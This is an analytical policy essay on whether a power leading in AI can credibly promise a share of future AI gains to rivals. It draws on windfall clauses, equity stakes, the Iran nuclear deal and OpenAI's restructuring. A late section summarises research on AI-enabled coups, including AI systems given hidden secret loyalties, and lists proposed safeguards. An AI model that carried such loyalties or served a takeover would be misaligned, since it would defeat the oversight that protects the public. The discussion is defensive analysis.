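| Above 10% | 50% | None | Nothing |

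The company would owe $488.12 billion, just under 10 per cent of its profit. At the same rates, a company whose profit equalled half of world output would owe about 44 per cent of its profit. The companies most able to ignore the obligation would therefore owe the largest share of their profit.

O'Keefe and colleagues want the money to benefit humanity broadly, so no particular rival would have a right to any of it. Dividing the $488 billion equally among the world's people would give a country with a sixth of them about $81 billion a year. That is 0.03 per cent of world output, which is very little to offer a great power for giving up a chance of dominance. To be part of a guarantee, a clause would have to name the laggard and pay it much more.

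Signing has a low expected cost, which makes the clause a weak signal. A company with a 1 per cent chance of earning such profits in 2060 would have taken on an expected cost of less than $1 billion in 2019. O'Keefe and colleagues think American law allows directors to sign because courts judge a corporate gift by its likely cost when the directors agree to it. They compare it to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when investors valued the company at about $100 million. He later made more than $5.3 billion from them, but the award was reasonable when the company made it.

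O'Keefe and colleagues worry that companies would use loopholes or creative accounting, and under their rates a company could owe far less by splitting up. If the $5 trillion company split into two equal halves, each would earn less than 1 per cent of GWP and owe about $22 billion. The total would fall from $488 billion to $45 billion. A careful contract would count the two halves as one company, but its drafters would have to foresee every similar arrangement.

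Companies have shown little interest in the windfall clause, although theory suggests that they should. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) models the decision to join and finds that companies benefit from joining in a wide range of scenarios, join more often when the race is more dangerous, and rarely want to withdraw after learning each other's capabilities. Yet Valenti writes in *The Intelligence Dividend* that the idea has "mostly sat on the shelf". He proposes reviving it with a fee of a few dollars per megawatt-hour on the electricity that large AI data centres use, or about half a cent for each hour that a chip runs. Electricity use is much easier to inspect than a company's accounts, and the fee would start before there was any windfall. OpenAI once capped its investors' returns but has since dropped the cap.

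### Claims on income that doesn't exist yet

Even a willing court might not enforce a sale of future AI income. Forethought points out that in most common-law countries, such as England and the United States, people generally can't transfer rights to income they expect from a contract nobody has made yet. That income isn't yet anyone's property. Courts have sometimes enforced such a promise once the income arrived, if the buyer had paid for it, but until then the buyer holds only a promise. Even when the income is certain, the law often stops people from signing it away, to protect them from bad bargains.

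How much this matters depends on how new wealth reaches its owners. If a government auctions new resources, people can set money aside today to bid for them. Nobody could legally own radio frequencies in the early twentieth century, for example, and the first American auction of them later raised more than $600 million. If the government instead gives every citizen an equal claim on the new resources, present wealth may become a tiny fraction of the total, and any large deal has to commit income that the parties don't yet have and so can't put in escrow. If the law forbids selling the new resources, the parties can trade only political influence over their use.

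The same problem would affect a deal between states. A leading state could promise 5 per cent of the profits of its AI companies, and then receive most of the gains through a military programme or resources it gave directly to its citizens. A company share exists today, even though the profits do not, and courts have a lot of practice protecting it. But it gives its holder a claim only on what that company earns.

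### Shares in the leading companies

Foreign states already own parts of leading American laboratories. Sovereign wealth funds from Singapore, Qatar and Abu Dhabi have backed Anthropic (Fortune, 2026). Singapore's fund, GIC, and the firm Coatue led Anthropic's $30 billion investment round in February 2026 (GIC, 2026). In May, GIC co-led another round, whose investors included Temasek, also owned by Singapore, and MGX, which Abu Dhabi backs (GIC, 2026, second announcement).

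Each of these governments probably bought at most a few per cent of Anthropic in either round. All investors together bought about 8 per cent in the February round, which valued the company at $380 billion, and about 7 per cent in the May round, which raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. The governments paid in cash and didn't stop any AI work in return, so their investments are weak evidence of whether a stake could persuade a rival to hold back.

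Larger stakes haven't brought control either. Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each in an offering that closed on 20 November 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the final prospectus gives Amazon 14.6 per cent of the company and Google 13.4 per cent. Their shares have the same claim on profits as ordinary shares but no vote on general matters. The seven co-founders jointly hold a single special share that carries 50.1 per cent of the general vote and no claim on profits.

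That general vote elects only three of the seven directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four, and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the Trust's trustees as having no financial interest in the company. A foreign state that held 5 per cent of the stock as ordinary shares would have a few per cent of the general vote and couldn't elect a director by itself.

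Amazon and Google have other ways to influence Anthropic. Sales through cloud providers' marketplaces brought in about 44 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). Suppliers' contracts also govern when Anthropic can draw on their financing and what happens if it doesn't pay rent. Zinner adds that the existence of these rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them to apply pressure. A laggard that held only shares would not have comparable influence.

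Nearly all the public stakes that politicians and companies have recently proposed are for Americans. In August 2025 the US government converted $8.9 billion of unpaid grants into about 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel, without taking a board seat or passing a law, according to betterthanrandom's *Wind of change*. OpenAI suggested a "Public Wealth Fund" in April 2026. By July its chief executive, Sam Altman, was suggesting that leading AI companies each give 5 per cent of their equity to American sovereign funds, according to a Financial Times report cited in Moon (2026), *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*.

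Anthropic announced its own fund in October. Under the plan in Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the fund would start with 5 per cent of the company's shares, if stockholders approved. The board could add 2 per cent for every 50 per cent rise in the company's value above a baseline. If each rise compounds on the last, a tenfold increase in value would allow five additions and bring the fund to 15 per cent. A laggard would want a share that grows along with the company's value. But a beneficiary would again be relying on a promise, because the additions are at the board's discretion and Anthropic wholly owns the fund. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) noted that the company hadn't said who would oversee the fund or receive its support.

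A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would create a much larger public stake. It would make AI companies with at least $200 million in yearly AI receipts give 50 per cent of their equity to a federal fund, with every owner contributing in proportion, according to the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Bill Summary*. The fund would pay dividends to taxpayers and support public services. It would also get board seats, according to LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left*. The Next Web (2026) reports that Sanders told Altman a voluntary offer of 5 per cent of profits was an attempt to buy off the public.

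Mollenkamp notes in *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders* that the bill is unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks called it "straight up confiscation of property". If a similar law did pass, a foreign state's 5 per cent stake would fall to 2.5 per cent within months. Congress could do this without any quarrel with the foreign owner, just by deciding that its own voters deserved more.

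China would have trouble getting such a stake. A federal committee reviews foreign investments for security risks and can press owners to sell, as it did with the Chinese company that owned the dating app Grindr until 2020. In 2024 Congress ordered TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app's American business or face a ban.

### What seizure does to a stake

Suppose the laggard receives 5 per cent of the leader's AI companies, and each year there is a 5 per cent chance that the leader's government will take the shares without paying for them. The chance that the laggard still has the shares after ten years is 0.95^10, or about 60 per cent. The expected value of its stake at that point is therefore about the same as that of a 3 per cent stake that nobody could seize. The chance of still having the shares falls to 36 per cent after twenty years and 21 per cent after thirty.

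Under the earlier condition for accepting a promise, a laggard that will receive 5 per cent needs a chance of payment about 1.5 times its chance of winning the race, if 10,000 units are at stake and utility is logarithmic. If the stake has a 60 per cent chance of surviving until the gains arrive, the laggard would stop racing only if it thought its chance of winning was below about 40 per cent. If the gains took twenty years, that threshold would fall to 24 per cent. The calculation also assumes that the companies' profits grow as fast as the leader's total gains.

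Assuming a steady 5 per cent risk is probably too optimistic, because the shares become more tempting to seize as their value rises, while the laggard becomes less able to retaliate. If the risk were 1 per cent a year for five years and 20 per cent a year for the next five, the stake would have only a 31 per cent chance of lasting ten years.

The economist Raymond Vernon described this pattern in his book on multinational companies, *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). A mining company can demand low taxes and other favourable terms before it invests, because the host government needs its money and expertise. Once the mine is dug, the company can't take it away and local staff learn to run it, so the government asks for better terms. Vernon called this the *obsolescing bargain*. Chile, for example, bought 51 per cent of the American company Kennecott's largest copper mine there in 1967 and nationalised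 the rest in 1971.

In an AI bargain, the laggard invests by showing restraint, which it can't take back either. Vernon's pattern fits mines and oil wells better than industries in which the foreign company keeps bringing new technology the host can't produce. A laggard that kept supplying something the leader needed would likewise be harder to push out.

Even very safe assets can also be seized quickly. Within days of Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the European Union and their allies blocked about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's foreign reserves, nearly half of the total. Russia still owned the money on paper but couldn't use it. It could still use its gold, which was in its own vaults. The governments that imposed the freeze were responding to a war of aggression, but they decided for themselves what conduct justified it. A leader with a laggard's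 shares in its custody could do the same, so avoiding war might not keep those shares safe.

Russia responded by trapping foreign investors' money in restricted accounts, and in 2023 it took temporary control of the local businesses of Danone and Carlsberg. When each side has investments in the other's territory, each can therefore retaliate if the other seizes its assets. This protects the laggard only as long as the leader's companies have a lot to lose in the laggard's territory.

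The leader's own constitution may offer some protection. The US Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes, and in 1931 the Supreme Court applied this to a Russian company whose shipbuilding contracts the government had taken over during the First World War. But the Court called the company a friendly alien, and the law gives the government far more freedom with an enemy's property.

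Two laboratories in the same country are in a better position, because one that dropped out of the race in return for 5 per cent of its rival could sue if the rival cheated it. Competition authorities might block the deal, however. The government could also seize or dilute the shares, but the leading laboratory wouldn't control that decision.

### Selling before the gains arrive

Equity has an advantage over other promises because a laggard that fears seizure can sell its shares. A share's price today includes the profits that investors expect later, so a sale partly solves Powell's problem that a rising power can hand over only what it already has. If the laggard sold its shares to American investors, it would be paid now for future gains. The buyers would then wait for the profits, and they could use votes and courts to protect themselves.

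At Anthropic's May valuation, a 5 per cent stake was worth about $48 billion, which is only about a quarter of one per cent of China's yearly output. A large sale would also push the price down. More importantly, the price reflects what investors currently expect. If AI is going to multiply wealth a thousandfold and most investors doubt it, a laggard that sells now will receive a small fraction of what its share would later be worth.

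Forethought gives an example of such a sale going badly. In the early 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about stock markets, so they sold their vouchers almost immediately for trivial sums, and a small group of insiders ended up with a huge share of the country's assets.

A government has better advisers than a Russian household had in 1992, but it could face similar pressures. It might need money during a recession, or its leaders might want to spend the proceeds before they leave office. Forethought also worries that the wealthy and well connected may understand the value of future claims before others do. In an AI race, the leader is likely to know the most, because it can see what its unreleased systems can do, so a laggard should be careful if the leader offers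 to buy back its stake. Rules against early sale would keep the laggard from selling too low, but they would also leave it exposed to seizure for longer. The laggard could sell part of its stake and keep the rest.

### Joint projects

Joint projects would give the laggard a part in building and controlling AI as well as an income from it. Forethought cites a 2025 proposal by Goldstein and Salib that major powers develop frontier AI together where they might otherwise race. As long as the United States and China shared a single project, neither would be ahead, so neither would need the other's promise of a future share. The international authority in the Baruch Plan had a similar purpose. But the stronger partner might leave the project, or take it over, when it is close to success.

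The philosopher William MacAskill has suggested Intelsat as a model. Eleven countries founded this international communications satellite organisation in 1964, when the United States had a large technical lead. An American company, Comsat, began with about 61 per cent of the ownership and votes and also managed the system. The founders treated these terms as temporary. The permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, tied members' shares to their use of the satellites and capped each member's votes at 40 per cent. Members could leave by giving notice. The American share shrank as other countries used the network more, and the organisation became a private company in 2001.

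So the United States accepted a falling share of the votes in Intelsat even though it dominated satellite technology. But it had a strong reason to. An international telephone call needs a station at each end, so the United States couldn't run a global network without foreign partners, whereas an AI leader could run its models alone. The Soviet Union, the main rival, set up its own satellite organisation and joined Intelsat only in 1991.

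Votes in Intelsat did not give European members control over American rockets. In the 1970s France and West Germany needed an American rocket for their Symphonie satellites, and the United States agreed to launch them only if they didn't compete commercially with Intelsat. European governments then paid for their own rocket, Ariane. Votes in a joint AI project would be similarly limited if one member supplied all the chips.

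*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, is a plan for "bridge powers", countries behind the United States and China that have substantial talent and computing power but too little to stay at the frontier alone. It estimates that the United States controls about 75 per cent of the world's AI compute, China 15 per cent and the European Union 5 per cent. It projects that the leading training run will cost about $6.6 billion by 2028 and the leading computing cluster about $20.6 billion, costs that a group could share. Of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China.

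Such a project would give its members a working system that no foreign government could switch off. But the chips would still come mostly from American companies, as Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge, so the US government could slow the project by changing its export rules.

The blueprint proposes a few shared facilities, managers who can act without long negotiations, and rights that might depend on what each country contributes. The founding members would decide whether to license the models, run them centrally or release them to everyone. The blueprint leaves open the hardest questions about control, including how members would vote, who would hold the weights and how a member could leave. These questions matter even more in a project that includes a leader, because custody of the weights largely determines what each member has if the project breaks up.

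| Custody of the weights | What a leader could do | What a cheated member would keep |
|---|---|---|
| One host country has them | Take over the site and lock the others out | Whatever its engineers learned |
| Every member has a full copy | Leave and keep developing alone | A working system that gradually goes out of date |
| Members hold pieces that only work together | Copy the whole model while it is running on computers it controls | A piece that is useless alone |

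Giving every member a full copy of the model best protects a member that is cheated, but any member could then misuse the model or let someone steal it. It also doesn't make the members equal. If the United States and China left with the same weights and the compute that Abecassis and colleagues estimate for each, the United States could run five times as many copies as China and would probably build the next system first. A laggard would do better if the project had also put a large share of its data centres on the laggard's territory. Voting rules can't replace this, because a member willing to seize a data centre can also ignore a vote.

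Forethought mentions the European Union as a case of gradual merging. Its members combined their trade policy, competition rules and, in many cases, their currencies, partly to become so dependent on each other that war would be unthinkable. Members can still leave, as Britain did in 2020, but its exit took more than three years. In an AI project, a delay that long might give the others time to rebuild their own programmes.

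### When ownership adds credibility

Ownership is most useful when it gives the laggard physical possession. When Russia's foreign reserves were frozen in 2022, it could still use its gold because the gold was at home. In AI, Abu Dhabi's MGX has invested in American laboratories, and the Emirati company G42 is building a large data centre in Abu Dhabi for OpenAI to use. If Washington froze the shares, the buildings and any chips already installed would still be in Abu Dhabi. The United States could stop sending new chips and cut off the software, so this protection would last only a few years.

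Know-how lasts longer because a government that can freeze foreign accounts still can't make foreign engineers forget how they trained a model. A laggard whose researchers had worked in a joint project could restart its own programme faster, so the leader's advantage would be more likely to stay temporary. But this would also spread dangerous capabilities, as any sharing of power would.

The third source of credibility is people in the leading country who would lose if it reneged. Belgium played this part for the frozen Russian reserves, most of which were at Euroclear, a financial company in Brussels. In 2025 the Belgian government resisted an EU plan to use the reserves for a loan to Ukraine, because it feared having to repay Russia if a court ruled against the plan. EU leaders decided to borrow the money themselves instead. Belgium wasn't trying to help Russia, and its objections made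 it harder to use the reserves outright but didn't give Russia access to them.

American shareholders might act the same way. Hornstein's *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds* reports that some of the largest public pension plans stand to gain from Anthropic's shares. If a foreign state owned the same kind of share, the US government couldn't cancel dividends for everyone without hurting retired teachers and police officers. It could still block only the foreign owner's dividends, and the other shareholders would object only if they thought doing so would lower the value of their own shares.

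How far the share price would have to fall for a seizure to cause a net loss depends on the size of the stake. If the government seized 5 per cent of a company worth $965 billion, it would gain about $48 billion. The other owners would lose more than that only if frightened investors drove the remaining shares down by more than about 5.3 per cent. With a 1 per cent stake, a fall of just over 1 per cent would be enough. Small stakes spread across many companies are therefore easier to protect than one large holding. Even then, the Treasury would collect the gain while private investors and pension funds bore the loss, so the laggard would be relying on those investors and funds being able to lobby Congress.

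## When the people who made the promise are replaced

A government can sincerely promise a future share to a party that falls behind without being able to predict what its successors will do. Shareholders and pension funds can lobby only the officials in office when the payment is due, and those officials may never have agreed to the bargain. President Roosevelt's promise of atomic cooperation with Britain, for example, lasted little more than a year after his death.

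Patell and Guest call this the *type shift problem*. The signalling game assumes that a government's type, restrained or aggressive, never changes. Real governments change type when new people take office or when the people already there come to want different things. No official has ever held the power that a decisive advantage would bring, so rivals may assume the worst about how that power would change whoever holds it.

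Their model adds a chance, *p*, that a restrained government turns aggressive before it gains its advantage. Even a laggard that trusts the present government completely will attack if *p* is above the threshold from that game, 25 per cent in the earlier example. Suppose each presidential election has a 10 per cent chance of bringing in an aggressive government. The chance of getting at least one aggressive government is 19 per cent over two elections and 27 per cent over three, so an honest president could reassure the laggard only if the danger would pass before the third election.

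The formula assumes that the penalty for aggression is too small to stop the new government. A large enough penalty would deter whoever held office, so a deposit can keep the promise credible after an election, which one president's good record can't do.

A promise to pay has to survive until the gains arrive. The laggard in an evenly matched race for 10,000 units needed at least a 54 per cent chance of receiving its half. If each election has a 10 per cent chance of producing a government that stops paying for good, the promise has a 59 per cent chance of surviving five elections and a 53 per cent chance of surviving six. If the risk is 20 per cent, the promise's chance of survival falls below 54 per cent at the third election.

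Democracies may be more likely than other states to keep their promises after a change of leader. Leeds, Mattes and Vogel, in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments* (2009), studied how alliances between pairs of states ended from 1919 to 1989. Undemocratic states were more likely to violate an alliance when a new leader relied on different groups for support. This effect was much weaker in democracies. The finding may not apply to guarantees of future shares, because allies usually share an enemy and these guarantees would go to a rival.

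### The Iran nuclear agreement

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from economic sanctions. Chinese diplomats therefore know the history of this deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, at first hand. Iran took about two thirds of its installed centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium) out of service, sent nearly all of its enriched uranium abroad and filled the core of a reactor with concrete. The other governments lifted sanctions only after the UN's nuclear inspectorate, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), confirmed these steps in January 2016.

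President Obama never submitted the 2015 Iran nuclear deal to the Senate as a treaty, because he didn't have the votes. In March of that year, before the deal was concluded, 47 Republican senators wrote to Iran's leaders that the next president could revoke such an agreement with the stroke of a pen. Iran accepted the deal anyway. It would get sanctions relief within months, and it kept its engineers and stored centrifuges. A party that is behind in AI can likewise accept a promise it expects to lapse, provided the benefits start early and it can restart its own programme.

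Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran in May 2018. He and other critics objected that it left out Iran's missiles and its support for armed groups, according to PBS. Inspectors had found Iran in full compliance and continued to do so for another year, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes. Two weeks after the withdrawal, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo set out 12 conditions for a new deal, including an end to all uranium enrichment, which the 2015 deal had allowed. In November the Treasury imposed sanctions on more than 700 people, companies, ships and aircraft, its largest such action against Iran in a single day (USIP's *Timeline* lists these steps). A successor can therefore demand more after the other side has already met the original terms, and nothing in the agreement penalised Washington for doing so.

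The European parties wanted to keep the bargain. President Hassan Rouhani had said Iran would stay in if the economic benefits continued, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran Nuclear Agreement and U.S. Exit* (2018). The European Union ordered its companies not to obey the American sanctions and let them sue for damages. Most companies with business in the United States left Iran anyway, and a European mechanism for trading with Iran failed. Co-signatories can't reliably guarantee benefits that have to pass through markets the defector controls. American companies with a stake in the deal couldn't save it either. Boeing had agreed to sell Iran's national airline 80 aircraft for $16.6 billion, but the Treasury revoked its licence.

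In May 2019 Iran began to exceed the limits in stages. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, it relied on paragraphs 26 and 36 of the agreement, which let it stop meeting its own commitments, wholly or in part, if the other side restored sanctions or broke its commitments. Iran could respond in proportion because it could still enrich uranium, but its pressure didn't bring the benefits back. When the Biden administration tried to revive the deal, Iranian negotiators asked for a guarantee that no later president would leave again. Biden could not give one, and the talks broke down in 2022.

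#### The clause that worked automatically

The agreement's drafters had also planned for Iranian cheating. Russia or China could normally have vetoed a UN Security Council resolution to restore sanctions. Under Resolution 2231, which endorsed the deal, the old sanctions would return if a party reported significant non-performance and the Council did not pass a resolution within 30 days to continue the relief. Any permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could veto that resolution. This procedure is called *snapback*.

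The United States tried to trigger the automatic return of UN sanctions on Iran in 2020, two years after leaving the nuclear deal. Thirteen of the Security Council's 15 members objected that a state outside the deal had no right to do this, and most governments ignored Washington's announcement that sanctions were back. Even an automatic penalty depends on agreement about who may trigger it.

Britain, France and Germany began the process of restoring sanctions on 28 August 2025, less than two months before the clause expired. They offered to extend the deadline if Iran returned to talks with the United States, met its obligations to inspectors and dealt with its highly enriched uranium. On 19 September, only four of the Security Council's 15 members voted to continue the relief. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions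 Relief*, China's delegate blamed the American withdrawal, which he said had left Iran no choice, and France's delegate answered that Iran had exceeded every limit since 2019. Russia and China failed to get a six-month delay a week later, and the sanctions returned on 27 September. They included an arms embargo, asset freezes and a ban on enrichment, Nichols (2025) reported for Reuters in *UN Arms Embargo, Other Sanctions Reimposed on Iran Over Nuclear Programme*.

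The snapback clause in the 2015 Iran nuclear deal worked as its drafters intended even though all three European governments in the deal had changed leaders, which is good evidence that a default rule can outlast the people who wrote it. But snapback protected the stronger side. If Iran broke the deal, sanctions returned even if Russia and China objected, whereas Iran's only remedy for an American breach was to stop performing too. A guarantee to the laggard would need a default that protects the weaker side, so that payments continue, or a penalty on the leader takes effect, unless the laggard agrees otherwise. Snapback also needed customs officers and banks around the world to apply the sanctions, which Russia and China said they would not recognise.

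By then Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites, in June 2025. They attacked again in February 2026, and Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes. A June 2026 memorandum to end the war would have waived American sanctions without permanently ending them, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026). Fighting then resumed. In August Press TV, Iran's state broadcaster, insisted on a binding and enforceable American commitment in *Without a binding ‘no aggression, no threat’ US guarantee* (2026). The bombing alone would explain that demand, so nobody can tell how much the events of 2018 contributed to it.

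Trump now wants what Iran wanted from Biden, a deal that would bind later presidents. Hilotin (2026), in *Iran war at crossroads*, quotes him in November asking for a deal that would "supersede the President" if a weak one followed him. Trump did not say how to achieve this. Hilotin points out that a successor can generally reverse an executive agreement, whereas a treaty needs the Senate's approval.

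### OpenAI and the cap on returns

A company can change its promise without an election. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit arm to raise money and capped investors' returns, with the first investors limited to 100 times their investment. Everything above the caps would go to the nonprofit, which also controlled the company. This promise was closer to a guarantee of future shares than any other leading AI developer's, because the caps would have mattered only if AI brought enormous profits.

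On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft, the largest investor, offered to hire him and anyone who followed, and more than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Many admired Altman, and many were also about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board. The directors had clear legal power to dismiss him, but they lost because the staff could leave and take the company's value with them.

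OpenAI then planned to separate the company from the nonprofit completely. In May 2025 it replaced this with a plan that kept the nonprofit in control, as The Decoder reports. It said it had listened to civic leaders and to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities there. The final terms, which took effect on 28 October 2025, removed the caps and gave every owner ordinary stock. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26 per cent stake, then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft holds roughly 27 per cent, and employees and other investors hold the rest. The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can replace them. It also has a *warrant*, which gives it a right to further shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

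To see what changed, suppose the caps had allowed all investors together to collect $1 trillion. (The real total depended on the terms of each investment.)

| Total paid out to owners | Nonprofit's share under the caps | Nonprofit's share with 26 per cent of the stock |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | Nothing | $0.26 trillion |
| $1.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion, plus whatever the warrant adds |

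The nonprofit does better under the new terms if OpenAI is very successful but AI does not transform the economy. If AI does transform the economy, which is the outcome a guarantee of future shares is meant for, the nonprofit does much worse unless the extra equity from its warrant makes up the difference. OpenAI's *Our structure* calls that equity "significant" but gives no number.

OpenAI gives serious reasons for its simpler structure. It says the structure lets it raise capital and attract talent, and that ordinary stock gives every owner an interest in growth. *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025), by the board's chair, adds that the nonprofit now has a way to get major resources before artificial general intelligence arrives. A right to profits above a cap is worth nothing if the company can't afford to keep up, and it provides no money until profits exceed the cap. At the end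 of 2025 the Foundation's shares and share rights were worth about $167 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). That made it the largest charity in the United States, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which cites The New York Times. It gave away about $41 million that year, or 0.02 per cent of its holdings, though it had held the stock for only two months.

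Critics doubt that the nonprofit got a fair price. More than 50 nonprofits formed a coalition, EyesOnOpenAI, to press regulators. *OpenAI IPO治理风险巨大 投资者警惕非营利控制* (2026), a summary of the case against OpenAI on the Chinese financial site 中财网, says that the conversion had no independent valuation and that a court might order OpenAI to hand over more equity. It also says that California's attorney general attached strict conditions to his approval and was investigating OpenAI by July 2026. OpenAI replies that the Foundation's directors were advised by independent financial advisers and approved the terms unanimously. In *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, Bracy (2026) raises a different concern, that a special class of share lets the Foundation control the board even if it sells its whole stake. She wants the Securities and Exchange Commission,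 which regulates American stock markets, to look into this before OpenAI sells shares to the public.

The makeup of the two boards is a bigger problem for anyone relying on such a promise. Of the eight Foundation directors OpenAI named after the restructuring, only Altman and Adam D'Angelo had been on the board before the 2023 crisis. Seven of the eight also sat on the company's board, although OpenAI agreed to move one more off it within a year. Almost the same people represented the party giving up the excess profits and the party gaining from the change. Humanity, the intended beneficiary, couldn't sue, but the attorneys general could. Their involvement probably helped to keep the nonprofit in control, but OpenAI still removed the profit cap. A laggard would need its own representatives to have a veto over any change, and no attorney general would act for a foreign state.

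### Seizure of power from inside

A laggard can study the rules that govern elections and boardroom votes, but a small group could also take control of the leading state, or of a company with comparable power, by force or fraud. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that advanced AI would make this easier, even in established democracies. Dictators have needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse, resign or reveal what they know. AI systems that outperform the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and attacking computer networks could replace many of them.

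Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* names three changes that would raise the risk of a coup: leaders could have an AI workforce loyal only to them, someone could give AI systems secret loyalties that are hard to detect, or a few people could have sole access to the most dangerous capabilities. *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025) describes the routes to power in the table. The last column matches each route with the safeguards that Davidson and his co-authors propose.

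| Route | What stands in the way now | What AI could change | Proposed safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subverting the existing armed forces | Soldiers may refuse illegal orders | Military systems obey one person, openly or secretly | Buy critical AI from several independent suppliers; audit systems for secret loyalties |
| Building a private force | Recruiting and arming thousands of people attracts attention | AI designs and runs the force with few people involved | Closer government oversight of frontier projects; give several parties access to the best systems |
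| An elected leader dismantling checks and balances | Judges, officials and police can resist or leak | AI does the work of officials who refuse | Set principles for government use of AI; enforce rules against misuse |

There are good reasons to doubt that this is likely. The plotters would need AI well beyond the best human experts in several fields at once, and they would need it before their competitors have it. If several companies have models of similar strength, a secret advantage may last only months. The plotters would also have to trust systems that developers can't yet reliably control. Rich democracies also have a strong record of survival. The political scientists Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi found in 1997 that no democracy had fallen in a country richer than Argentina was in 1975.

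That record is weaker evidence than it looks, because those democracies all depended on large numbers of soldiers, officials and workers, a dependence AI might remove. A laggard also has to consider the risk over decades. If the chance of a successful takeover were 1 per cent a year, it would be 26 per cent over 30 years. That risk alone would be about the most the laggard would accept in the example from Patell and Guest.

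A takeover would hurt the laggard because most of its possible protections inside the leading state are checks on the executive. Laws requiring Congress to approve a first strike, courts that protect foreign shareholders and officials who leak evidence of cheating would all stop working if one group controlled the government. AI systems bound to keep an agreement might resist the new rulers, but not if those rulers could retrain them. The rulers could also disown the promise. The Bolsheviks repudiated the tsar's foreign debts three months after they seized power, although international law treats a state as the same debtor whoever governs it. In 2014 Putin suggested that Russia's commitments to Ukraine no longer applied because a revolution there had created a new state. The new rulers might still pay for a while in return for foreign recognition.

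The laggard therefore has a direct interest in how the leader governs its own AI, and some arrangements that look convenient for a guarantee would weaken it. A single national AI project would be easier to inspect and tax than several companies, but it would also give a few people sole access to the best systems. Sharing frontier systems among several parties lowers the risk of a coup. If the laggard were one of those parties, the leader would also be sharing power with it, with the disadvantages that has for the leader.

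### What outlasts a change of leaders

The Panama Canal is an encouraging precedent for making such a promise by treaty. In 1977 President Carter signed treaties that committed the United States to hand over the canal at the end of 1999, and the Senate approved them with one vote to spare. Ronald Reagan had campaigned against giving up the canal but kept the promise as president, as did his two successors, even though American troops invaded Panama in 1989. Three circumstances made the promise easier to keep. Panama took over land and jobs in stages from 1979, so each president inherited a transfer already under way. American commanders had doubted that they could protect the canal from sabotage if Panamanians turned hostile. The canal also mattered less to American power by the 1990s than it had in 1914, whereas a leader would expect AI to matter more over time.

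Treaties without such support are easier to leave. George W. Bush ended the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 by giving six months' notice, without a Senate vote, although the Senate had approved the treaty. In 2023 Congress passed a law that forbids a president to leave NATO without an act of Congress or the consent of two thirds of the Senate. Congress could protect a guarantee in the same way, although no court has tested such a law.

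Widely spread ownership can survive a change of government because the owners remain when the officials leave, but owners defend their own interests. At OpenAI, the employees and investors who might have protected a promise were the people whose returns the profit cap limited, so they had a financial reason to oppose the cap.

Leverage held abroad depends least on who governs. China's control of magnet supplies and a host country's power over the leader's chips would affect a new president as much as the old one. The Strait of Hormuz shows both the strength and the limits of such leverage. Vice President JD Vance blamed the war and its effect on prices for his party's losses in the November 2026 midterm elections, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026). Voters seem to have punished Trump for the cost of fuel, though they would probably never punish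 a president for breaking his word to Iran. Trump conceded that the war had raised costs but said he would do it again.

Little protects private assurances, executive agreements, sanctions waivers or a board's own rules once the people who made them leave. A laggard that has only these can still ask to receive benefits early. Iran got less than three years of sanctions relief from the 2015 nuclear deal, but no later president could take back what it had earned in that time.
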